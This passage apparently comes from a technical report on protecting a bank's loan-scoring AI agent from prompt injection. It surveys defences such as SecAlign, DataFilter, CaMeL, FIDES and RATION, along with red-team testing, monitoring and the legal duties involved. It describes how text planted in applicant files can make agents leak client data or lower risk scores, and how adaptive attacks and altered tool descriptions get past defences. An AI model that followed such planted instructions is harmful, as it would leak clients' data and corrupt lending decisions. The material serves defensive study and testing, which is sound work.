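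Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, even against one model in one setting. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without extra safeguards. If attempts on the graphical interface had been independent, 20 would have been enough for a 98% chance of success. Attacks on some targets therefore evidently fail however often someone tries, but the bank can't tell in advance which of its files are among them.

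### Marking documents as data

The easiest way to mark a document is to put delimiters around it and tell the model anything between them is data. Developers also repeat the user's request after the document, so the model reads it last. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested six such simple defences, including warnings, keyword filters and a second model as judge, on nine open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks came from the banking part of AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel and banking jobs with planted instructions.

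Without a defence, the attacks took control of the agents in 82% to 100% of scenarios, and almost none of the defences helped much. Repeating the user's request did not protect one of the models. Its attack success rate rose by about one percentage point, or around six of 576 scenarios, which could easily be noise.

Ordinary delimiters are weak because an applicant can type them too. StruQ, a training method, replaces them with reserved tokens. *LocalAlign* (2026) describes how the software that prepares the model's input keeps these tokens out of all documents, so only the developer can mark where trusted text begins. The developer then trains the model to respond only to the trusted request, using inputs with and without planted instructions.

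SecAlign, StruQ's successor, also shows the model the answer it should avoid. Suppose the trusted request is to summarise a business plan and the plan contains an unrelated question. The preferred answer $y_w$ is the summary, and the rejected answer $y_l$ replies to the question. Let $r(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer $y$, divided by the probability that the same model gave it before training. Training minimises

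$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ scales the comparison. The loss falls when the summary becomes more likely than it was before training and the reply to the planted question becomes less likely.

SecAlign appeared to leave models almost as useful as before until Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, tested it on agents. The training examples had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent's input is often the user's own request. One such model returned nothing when asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment.

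Chen and colleagues moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning and used the model's own answers as training examples. When trained with the instructions only at the end, Llama 3.3 70B completed 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks. With mixed positions, it completed 84.5%, up from 59.8% before this training. The attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 1.9%.

Results against determined attackers are worse. The 13 models in the Gray Swan competition included a 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model from Meta, and participants beat it too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which an automated search for effective wording beat StruQ in 80% to 100% of cases. That search needs the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open.

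The bank can use this training only on a model whose weights it controls. If it rents a proprietary model, it can put documents in the part of the input that the provider reserves for tool results and rely on the provider's training. This probably helps a little, at no extra cost. The training assumes an honest user, so it doesn't protect against a loan officer who types the attack. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) also links this kind of training to refusals of harmless requests.

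### Filtering documents first

A filter works with any model, including one rented from a provider, because it changes only the text the model is given. DataFilter is a small language model that receives the task and the document and returns the document without the planted instructions. It needs the task because not every instruction in a document is an attack. An email with the week's to-do list is almost all instructions, so a filter that removed every instruction would delete nearly the whole email.

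Wang and colleagues report that, on average over several test sets, DataFilter reduced the attack success rate from over 40% to about 2% and made the protected model about 1% less useful. They tested several known attack techniques but not automated searches for wording that beats the filter. They concede that the most advanced of those searches can break all existing defences, so the 2% figure is of little use to the bank in estimating how often an attacker who has studied the filter would succeed.

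A detector from August 2026 tries to deal with such people in advance. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, classify each sentence partly by how much it changes the meaning of everything around it. Let $\phi$ turn a text into an embedding, $q$ be the user's request, $s$ the document and $s_{-j}$ the document without sentence $j$. The detector describes the sentence $s_j$ by two embeddings placed side by side:

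$$x_j = \big[\,\phi(s_j)\,,\ \ \phi(q,s)-\phi(q,s_{-j})\,\big]$$

The first part describes the sentence alone, and the second part describes what the sentence adds to the request and the document. A sentence with payment details fits an invoice but is out of place in a business plan, and the second part can reflect that difference.

The researchers then added paraphrased attacks to the training data. A setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 controls how much weight those examples get, and a higher value makes the detector harder to evade but more likely to delete harmless sentences. They found that their detector beat earlier ones, including under adaptive paraphrasing, though sometimes only in usefulness or only in security. The best balance varied between subject areas, so the bank would have to tune the detector on its own loan files.

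Financial text seems to be difficult for defences of this sort. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested defences against planted text written in the style of the surrounding professional document. Having a model paraphrase the document first worked better than the guard model Llama Guard 4. But a defence that halved attack success on Claude Haiku could be useless on Llama 3.1 8B, and none removed the risk in financial documents. The samples were small, with at most 90 trials per combination. Paraphrasing would also be a problem for the loan agent, because the bank wants to check each extracted figure against the applicant's exact words.

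Guard models also tend to be trained on the wrong data for this work. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), who work for a company that connects agents to business software, point out that open guards learn from chat messages, not from the records that tools return. FinVault's results fit that explanation, as the most practical guard flagged 30% of legitimate requests.

If the bank uses a filter, the filter shouldn't silently delete evidence. A sentence such as "the borrower must repay in full if the ratio exceeds four" looks like an order, so the filter might remove it even though it matters a great deal to the score. The software can keep the original document and send each removed sentence to a person for review.

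### CaMeL on a loan file

Filters and training are meant to make the model recognise planted instructions. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, is based on the assumption that the model will sometimes miss them, so it prevents the model from acting on them. One model plans, another reads, and an ordinary program called an interpreter carries out the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains these parts.

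Suppose the loan officer asks the agent to rate the business plan, score the file and email them the result. The plan contains a planted request to email the payment history to an outside address.

1. The planning model receives the officer's request and the list of tools, but nothing from the file. It writes a short program:

```
plan   = read_document("business plan")
rating = ask_reader("How strong is this plan?", plan,
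                    ["strong", "adequate", "weak"])
result = score_file(rating)
send_email(officer, result)
```

2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the business plan with two tags. One records where it came from (the applicant), and the other records who may read it (the officer and the risk team).
3. The interpreter gives the document to the reading model, which has no tools and must return one of the three words. The planted request reaches this model, but the model has no way to send an email.
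4. The interpreter stores the rating and tags it as derived from the applicant's document. The planning model never sees the document.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the tool, its inputs and their tags. The bank's policy allows an email only if the address comes from the bank's own records and the recipient may read the contents. The officer's address passes.

The payment history stays inside the bank because no line of the program emails it. Text planted in the document can't add such a line, because the program is complete before the document arrives.

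The tags are necessary because an attacker can also interfere with a step that belongs in the plan. If the officer had asked the agent to write to the address given in the cover letter, planted text could have made the reading model extract a different address. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) makes the same point with the example of an altered recipient address. In the officer's case, the tag would show that the address came from an outsider's document, and the policy would block the email.

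CaMeL does not, however, stop the business plan from misleading the reading model about the plan's quality. If planted instructions or invented contracts lead that model to answer "strong" when the plan is weak, every check still succeeds, because the answer is one of the three permitted words and the program passes it to the scoring service as designed. The bank could write a policy that keeps anything derived from the applicant's text away from the scoring service, but then the business plan couldn't count at all. Only the limit on how far text can move the score restricts this damage.

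According to figures that Narisetty and colleagues collected, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. None of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the design treats the model as a black box, so it also works with rented models.

A bank with several agents has to keep instructions separate from untrusted data when the agents communicate. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gave each agent its own copy of CaMeL, and a few attacks still worked. In each one, text from an untrusted source ended up in one agent's instruction to the next, whose planning model then treated it as trusted. Sending instructions and data through separate channels between the agents stopped these attacks.

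Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any of it runs. The policies in CaMeL examine one tool call at a time, so they can't easily enforce a rule such as "every conflict between the documents and the records must reach a person before the run ends." The added check examines every path through the plan and rejects the plan if any path breaks the rule. It then gives the planning model that path so that the model can write a better plan. Rejecting a bad plan before it runs avoids paying for the model calls it would have made.

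### Labels that limit the planner

A fixed plan is awkward when the agent has to react to what it finds. FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planner continue to make decisions during the task but tracks labels on everything it reads. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rule for combining two pieces of data $x$ and $y$ into a result $z$:

$$\text{readers}(z)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y) \qquad \text{writers}(z)=\text{writers}(x)\cup\text{writers}(y)$$

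Suppose a memo is based on a payment history that the officer and the risk team may read, and a note that the officer and the analyst may read. Only the officer may read the memo. If the applicant wrote part of either source, the applicant counts as a possible writer of the memo.

When a tool returns something less trusted than what the planner has read so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have an isolated model answer a question about it in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, too little to encode an email address, so a policy may let such an answer influence an action that normally requires trusted data.

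That exception is sensible for many office tasks but dangerous at the bank. The question "Does this file need review?" also has a 1-bit answer, and a dishonest applicant cares only about that answer. The bank should allow the exception only where a wrong answer does little harm.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but it didn't without the policy checks, so labels alone are not enough. Under those policies, it completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o than a simpler planner that also tracked labels, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. It doesn't prevent leaks through the order in which the agent calls its tools, which an outsider may be able to observe. It also depends on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it, so the bank should make "untrusted" the default.

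### Access control by accumulated risk

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026) starts from the observation that a series of permitted actions can add up to a harmful one. In its example, an attacker plants text that causes an agent to restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is allowed, but together they keep the service offline. Most of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine.

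RATION checks each tool call against two sets of rules before it runs. The first set comes from the user's request and can include a permitted recipient or a maximum amount. The second set is based on earlier runs of similar tasks, including which tools they used, how many calls they made, how many of those calls changed something, and how many tokens they used. The limit for each count is normally its 95th percentile, the value that only 5% of past runs exceeded.

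A call that breaks the user's limits or uses an unexpected tool never runs. If a call exceeds one of the counts, the software pauses, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then raises the limit for that count by half. If the limit starts at 20 calls because 95% of loan files need no more than that, it would rise to 30, 45 and then 67 after three pauses. The bank could be stricter and end the run at the second pause, because it handles all its files in much the same way.

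These call counts can reveal that an agent has started doing something else, but not that its risk score is false, because a false score takes as many calls as a true one.

Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences. The table gives some of their results on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and DTap. DTap is newer, covers 14 fields and uses attacks devised by an AI agent. The agent under test ran on GPT-4.1 in AgentDojo and GPT-5.4 in DTap. "Tasks" means tasks completed when nobody attacked.

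| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo: tasks | DTap: attacks | DTap: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 86.0% | 38.7% | 80.7% |
| Marking documents (Spotlighting) | 53.7% | 87.2% | 31.3% | 78.0% |
| Repeating the request | 48.1% | 86.1% | 32.5% | 77.7% |
| Detector (Prompt Guard 2) | 36.1% | 85.4% | 38.1% | 80.0% |
| Detector (DataSentinel) | 19.8% | 52.7% | 21.6% | 45.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 42.5% | 28.4% | 68.7% |
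| RATION | 0.0% | 83.6% | 16.5% | 80.4% |

The simple markings add almost no overhead but offer little protection. Prompt Guard 2 made almost no difference on DTap, while DataSentinel stopped more attacks but also blocked much of the ordinary work. RATION performed best, but its own developers ran the comparison, and they built its limits from earlier runs of similar tasks in the same test sets. A bank whose loan files resemble one another would have the same advantage. In one DTap field, RATION used about a third more tokens than the undefended agent.

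CaMeL completed only half as many AgentDojo tasks as the undefended agent here, a much larger drop than the one reported elsewhere, from 84% to 77%. Those earlier figures came from o3, a reasoning model, and weaker models have difficulty writing a correct plan in advance. CaMeL completed no tasks in another test set, where the agent must change its plan as it learns more. Scoring loan files is more predictable, so the drop in completed tasks should be much smaller at the bank. CaMeL's weak result on DTap also shows that a defence that stops almost all attacks in one test set may not do so in another.

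### What adaptive attacks have shown

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

Those 12 defences relied on prompts, training or detection. None controlled actions from outside the model, as CaMeL and FIDES do, so the result doesn't show that such designs fail. It does show that a near-zero attack success rate against a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence, and Narisetty and colleagues object that most of the published evidence for CaMeL and FIDES is of that type.

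They are likely to hold up better because clever wording can change what a model concludes, but it can't change a line of code that compares an email address with the client record. An attacker has to find something the code permits, such as a source with the wrong label or a harmful value in an allowed field. An adaptive attacker who wants a lower risk score doesn't need to defeat CaMeL, because the design already includes an allowed field that can carry a harmful value.

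There is little direct evidence. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small open model. Progent checks every tool call against rules about which tools and inputs are permitted. It reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They call this a single small data point, and they didn't try a stronger automated search for attacks.

Du and colleagues ran automated searches against RATION in the telecoms part of DTap. Attack success rose from 6.4% with fixed attacks to 12.0% and 15.7% with two kinds of search. Most of the successful attacks bypassed RATION's checks by altering the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION treats as trustworthy. When the software restored the original descriptions before each run, the success rate fell to 1.2% for both kinds of search. The bank's tool descriptions therefore need the same version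 control as the system prompt.

### An order for a small team

A bank with two or three developers can't build all of this at once. It could proceed in this order:

1. **Limits in code.** The team removes tools that the agent doesn't need, closes outbound channels and limits how far text can move the score. These measures come first because they work the same way whatever the planted text says, and because the limit on the score is the only one here that also restrains false evidence.
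2. **A fixed plan.** The loan agent takes nearly the same steps for every file, so a developer can write the four-line program above once, and no model has to plan anything. The reading model gets the documents, has no tools and fills in fixed fields. The team gets most of CaMeL's protection without its failed plans or much of its token cost. Officers who want to ask open questions about a file can use a separate, read-only chat.
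3. **A resistant model.** The team picks from the models that do well in several tests by different organisations, then fixes the version. It can do this while building the first two, but shouldn't treat it as a substitute for them, since a good model still fails sometimes and an attacker can practise on it.
4. **Marked documents.** Placing documents in the part of the input meant for tool results takes an afternoon. The bank should do it and then assume that it doesn't work.
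5. **Counts of tool calls.** After a few hundred files, the logs show how many calls a normal run makes. A limit based on them takes little code and catches an agent that has wandered off its task.
6. **A filter, at first only for alerts.** A filter comes late because its false alarms take up reviewers' time every day, and because its results against adaptive attackers are the least certain. For the first month it should only write to a log. The team can then see how many honest files it would have stopped before deciding whether to let it stop any.

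Training a model to ignore planted instructions makes sense only if the bank already runs an open model and has staff who can retrain it. Full label tracking, as in FIDES, becomes worthwhile when the agent has to choose its own steps or pass data among several agents. Until then, a small team will probably get more from checking that its few rules cover every tool the agent can still call.

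## Testing the agent, monitoring it and responding to an attack

The hypothetical bank can't determine from published attack rates whether its own safeguards work. It has to decide what would count as a failure and then attack its own agent.

### What counts as a failure

Tests need separate definitions for leaks and wrong scores, because a run can pass on one and fail on the other. In FinVault, for example, an agent refused an oversized loan but quoted the lending limits.

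A leak occurs when a protected item reaches, through any channel, a person or system that isn't entitled to it. The testers first list the protected items, such as the weights, the cutoff, the analysts' notes and everything about other clients. They put a unique made-up string in each one so a program can search for it in memos, saved files, emails and attempted web requests. The program will miss a paraphrase, so someone must also read a sample of the outputs. If the network blocks a request that contains one of these strings, the testers count it separately as a near miss, because the model did what the attacker wanted and another safeguard stopped the leak.

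Some leaks are also much worse than others. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, propose a measure that takes account of this. They tested 989 requests for harmful financial help, and three language models judged each answer. Leaving out a deduction for disagreement among the judges, an answer's score is

$$r = \alpha\, p_{\text{safe}} - (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{harm}}\, w\, g$$

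Here $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the share of judges who found that the model refused and offered a harmless alternative, and $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the share who found a harmful disclosure. The weight $w$ is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, averaged over the judges who found harm. The factor $g$ reduces the penalty if the answer includes a legal or ethical disclaimer, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between reward and penalty.

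The severity weights are useful, but the bank shouldn't rely on the average. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the judges always agree, 95 answers are safe and five are severe disclosures without a disclaimer. The average is then +0.45, which looks healthy even though the agent has leaked five times. A disclaimer also doesn't make leaked weights secret again. The bank should therefore list every severe leak individually, whatever the average.

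A score attack succeeds if planted text moves the score by more than it normally varies, or changes whether a person reviews the file. Memos need a separate test, in which testers list the facts a fair memo on each file must contain, such as three late payments, and count a failure whenever planted text causes the memo to omit one.

### Testing a copy of the whole system

Testing the model alone would miss flaws like the one in SearchLeak, where the safeguard worked but ran too late. The bank therefore tests the complete system in an isolated copy:

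1. Developers build the copy with the same model version, system prompt, tools, filters, scoring service and permissions as the live agent. With narrower permissions, the test would miss real leaks. With broader ones, it would find leaks that can't happen.
2. They fill it with invented clients. Real records would be at risk from the test itself.
3. They send all outgoing email to a test mailbox and all web requests to a program that records them and returns prepared pages. Before the first attack, a tester tries to reach a real outside address from the copy and confirms that it fails.
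4. Testers go through the bank's list of inputs row by row. They plant text where an applicant could, then where a stranger or an analyst could, and they also log in as a loan officer and put pressure on the agent in chat.
5. Some of the planted text gives instructions, and some only makes false claims. The false claims should look like ordinary documents, with nothing to mark them as a test.
6. People who know the defences get several days to adjust their attacks to them. The bank keeps some of the resulting attacks away from the developers, who might otherwise tune the agent to pass those particular tests.

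The testers also run honest files through the same copy, because an agent that sends every file to a person can't be tricked into skipping a review but is useless to the bank. The bank can check whether higher scores went with more defaults on old loans with known outcomes. It should also record how many honest files the safeguards stopped, and how long each file took and how much it cost to process.

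Banks will find little published evidence to compare their results with. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on fraud detection and investigation. None reported calibration (whether, for example, about 10% of cases given a 10% risk turn out to be fraud), and most included no adversarial testing. Gabani proposes that the evidence for any such system cover at least its time budget, cost per decision, decision threshold, the soundness of its explanations and its performance under attack. The review has a single author and covers little traditional bank fraud. Banks may also keep their results private to avoid helping attackers.

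### Measuring a shift in the score

Because the model's scores vary between runs, the testers first score each file several times without any planted text. They then add the text and score it the same number of times. For each file, the shift is the difference between the two averages:

$$\Delta = \bar{s}_{\text{planted}} - \bar{s}_{\text{clean}}$$

If single scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the testers run each version $n$ times, chance alone gives $\Delta$ a standard deviation of about $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. If $\sigma$ is 2 points, for example, one run of each version gives $\Delta$ a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a drop of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Ten runs of each reduce the standard deviation to about 0.9 points, which makes a drop of 3 points hard to explain by chance.

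The average shift doesn't show how many decisions changed. For that, the testers count the runs in which a file that should go to a person scores 60 or below. Some of these happen without an attack. A file that averages 61 with a standard deviation of 2 would fall to 60 or below in about 31% of ordinary runs, if the scores follow a bell curve. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

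| Average score without planted text | Average shift | Runs at 60 or below, without planted text | Runs at 60 or below, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61–65 | −3.2 | 14% | 66% |
| 66–70 | −3.4 | 1% | 12% |
| Over 70 | −3.1 | 0% | 0% |

Planted text moves scores in all three groups by about the same amount, but most of the changed decisions are for files just above the cutoff of 60. Decisions in the top group, where files average over 70, can't change because text can move the code's score by at most five points. A file in that group must have a code score above 65, and text can't lower that to 60.

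The testers should also record the change the model proposed before the code applied the limit. If the model proposed −25 and the code cut this to −5, the final score doesn't show how strongly the text influenced the model. The bank needs that information before it considers raising the limit. Since a rival may want a higher score, the testers should try to push scores both up and down.

### How much a number of trials can show

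Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts to extract the cutoff, and all of them fail. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of 300 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%$$

If all 300 trial attacks fail, as many as one attack in a hundred might still work. A single success would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

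The trials also have to be independent. Testers who write 30 texts and run each one ten times have 300 runs. If the model reacts to a given text in much the same way every time, those runs provide little more information than 30 trials would, and the limit is closer to 10%. Adding texts is usually more useful than repeating runs. The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones tested, because nobody can draw a random sample of what future attackers will invent.

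Small rates add up over many attempts. If an attacker made 50 independent attempts at 2.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate in FrontierBreach, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - (1-0.024)^{50} \approx 70\%$$

Real attempts may not be independent, which can make the true figure much lower or higher. Suppose an attack works 24% of the time on one file in ten and never on the others, which also averages 2.4%. Someone who tries 50 times on a single file then has only about a 10% chance of success, roughly the chance that the file is vulnerable. Fifty applicants who each try once on their own file still have a 70% chance that at least one succeeds.

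An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 70%. Dimino and colleagues found that attackers who kept adapting over a conversation got harmful answers more often, and that the harm became more serious. Their tests used requests that a model should refuse. A loan applicant who never sees the agent's reply has much less to learn from than those attackers had, but a loan officer using a chat window is in almost the same position as they were. Limits on reruns and questions therefore matter most in the chat window.

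### When to test again

A test result applies only to the combination of model, system prompt, tools and data that was tested. The UK government's *AI Insights* warns that tests and safeguards rarely transfer fully from one model version to another, and calls for automated, continuous testing.

A supplier can also change the model without telling its customers. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026) lists this as a separate risk because the change can undermine earlier tests even though the bank has altered nothing. Keeping to one version of the model helps, where the supplier allows it, though FINOS adds that some variation would remain.

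The bank could split the work into three schedules:

- After every change to the prompt, a tool description or a filter, the release process runs a short automatic set of perhaps 50 honest files and 100 attacks.
- Every night, the software rescores a few fixed files with the live version. If their average moves by more than ordinary variation, someone asks the supplier what has changed.
- Before a new model goes live, and at least once a year, people repeat the full test with new attacks.

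The short test set becomes easier to pass over time because developers fix the weaknesses it reveals. The bank should add every successful attack to it, including those found in the live system.

### Watching the live agent

Some attacks will differ from everything in the test, so the bank also has to watch the agent at work. For each run, the software should log:

- the officer's name, the request, the file number and the time
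- the model version and the hash of the system prompt
- a hash and the source of every document and retrieved passage, with a copy of the text
- every tool call, with its inputs and result
- the code's score, the change the model proposed and the final score
- the memo, and what the reviewer decided

These logs contain everything the agent read, so they are as sensitive as the client files. The agent should be able to add entries but never read, change or delete them. If the bank uses a language model to search the logs for anything odd, planted text reaches that model too, so simple counts and rules are safer for raising alarms.

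**Decoy records.** The bank already has a made-up client whose name it blocks in outgoing messages. An alarm on reads of that client's record can reveal a failure much earlier. The client has no loan file, so no agent run should ever open the record, and a single read means that the limits on access have failed somewhere. The alarm has to exclude backups and portfolio reports, which may read the record legitimately. It won't detect an attack that stays within the applicant's own file.

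**Score drift.** Suppose the text in a file normally changes the score by an average of −0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 3, but the average for 40 files from one broker is −2.3. The average of 40 files typically varies by about $3/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.47$ points by chance. This broker's average is 1.8 points below normal, almost four times that amount, and chance alone would hardly ever produce such a gap even among 200 brokers. The broker may have better clients or write better applications, so the gap justifies only reading the files. This method would not detect a single manipulated file.

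**Random checks.** A successful attack on the score keeps the file out of human review, so the bank can have a person fully review a random 2% of the files that skipped it. If 800 of every 1,000 files skip review, that means 16 extra reviews. If planted text had let through 1% of the skipped files, the sample would have about an 80% chance of including at least one manipulated file after 10,000 applications. If it had let through 0.1%, the chance would be only 15%. The reviewer would still have to notice that something was wrong.

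**Filter alarms.** Suppose a filter catches 95% of manipulated files and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one file in 1,000 is manipulated. Out of 10,000 files:

| | Files | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 10 | 9.5 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 99.9 |

Only about one alarm in 12 is real. At 12 minutes each, the roughly 109 alarms take 22 hours to check, which is probably manageable for 10,000 loans. The bigger danger is again that reviewers stop paying attention. If 1% of files were manipulated, about the rate that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found among résumés, nearly half of the alarms would be real. The bank won't know its own rate at first, and the first few months of alarms will give only a rough estimate, because the filter misses some attacks and its 95% detection rate may not hold for real ones.

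### Responding to an attack

If a reviewer finds text in a payment description that appears to have lowered a score, the bank has five things to do, roughly in this order.

To stop the agent, an administrator revokes its tokens, which ends any runs in progress. Scoring every file by hand would take 200 hours per 1,000 files at 12 minutes each, so the bank needs a fallback it has already tested. The scoring service can continue on verified records alone, with the text adjustment set to zero. The bank then loses true warnings from news and documents, so it should have people review more of the files near the cutoff until the agent is back. If there are signs that someone changed the prompt or the scoring service, the fallback is also unsafe and has to stop.

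Before anyone repairs anything, staff should preserve the evidence. They copy the logs, the system prompt, the tool settings and the affected documents to a store that the agent's developers can't change, and record a hash of each. If a developer deletes the payment description as a precaution before it is copied, that removes the best evidence of what happened.

**Responders need to find every affected case.** A search for the exact text finds identical copies, and searches by sender, author and similar wording may find altered ones. The search also has to cover anything the agent wrote after reading the text, including archived memos.

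The software rescores each affected file several times without the injected text or anything derived from it, then compares the results with the original score. Suppose the search finds 37 affected files. In 28, the score stays within its normal variation. In seven, it changes, but not enough to affect where the file was sent. The other two skipped a review they should have had, so a person now reviews both loans. The bank may not be able to cancel a loan it has already paid out, but it can monitor it more closely. If the text raised an applicant's risk score and the bank refused the loan, it owes the applicant a new decision, and any explanation it gave for the refusal may have been wrong.

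Planted text in a file doesn't prove that the applicant put it there. A broker or an accountant may have added it, or a stranger may have sent a two-cent payment with the text in the payment message. The bank should ask how the text got there before it accuses anyone of fraud.

The response plan should name in advance who decides whether regulators, clients, the model's supplier and insurers must be notified of an attack, because some notification deadlines are shorter than a weekend. Before restarting the agent, the bank adds the attack to its test set and checks that the repaired version resists it and several variations.

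### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act is the most specific law on manipulation. It classifies AI that assesses the creditworthiness of natural persons as high-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. As under the GDPR, natural persons include sole traders but not companies, so this category covers only some of the loan agent's files. It doesn't cover an agent that scores corporate suppliers or security alerts.

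Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", according to the text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal. Their security measures must cover, where appropriate, inputs designed to make the model err and attacks on confidentiality. That fits both instructions planted by an applicant and attempts to extract the rules. It is less clear whether the article covers manipulation by a loan officer, who is an authorised user, or an invented contract in an otherwise normal business plan, which arguably exploits no flaw in the system.

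These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. For stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association.

Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate. It leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) finds shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms to what machine-learning researchers can measure. Until there are agreed standards, a bank has to set its own pass mark and be able to defend it, which will be far easier if the bank writes the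 mark down before the test.

US banks must already tell their regulator about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). The rule targets incidents that materially disrupt a bank's operations, so one leaked client file might not trigger it, but state privacy laws may still require the bank to tell the client.

Since 2018, the GDPR has given companies in the EU 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The European Commission proposed a longer deadline in November 2025, so a response plan should cite whichever version is in force. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes unlawful alteration of personal data as well as disclosure, so a manipulated score for a sole trader might count even if no data leaked.

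### Guidance that no one can enforce

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance that American banks used in testing their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026.

The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so it doesn't cover the loan agent, but it may cover the scoring service. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories. If the bank estimated the service's weights statistically from past loans, the service probably qualifies as a model, and the guidance on validation and monitoring is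 relevant. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank for not following it.

The exclusion doesn't mean a bank can leave its agent untested. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* points to the sentence after it, under which a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI, including its use in lending, in every routine examination but had not yet prescribed specific practices.

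In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. It uses the term "Super Intelligence", which the OCC now uses for everything previously called AI. The framework suggests judging an AI system by the consequences of failure, how much it decides by itself and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. By that standard, the loan agent's riskiest feature is that files scoring 60 or below move on without human review.

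Many of the framework's suggestions match the steps above. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess an AI system after any material change, monitor rare but harmful events as well as average performance, and test how it would suspend the system and recover. The framework isn't binding, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks can still use it to prepare for questions their examiners may ask.

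State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar material. In September, their umbrella organisation published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

OWASP's lists of risks, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, and the FINOS framework are voluntary too, unless a contract or a regulator requires one of them. FINOS is probably the most convenient starting point for a bank, because its catalogue is written for finance and links risks and safeguards to the AI Act, NIST and OWASP. A completed checklist shows that the bank has considered each risk, but the bank still needs the test results, including the attacks that worked, to show that its agent resists manipulation.
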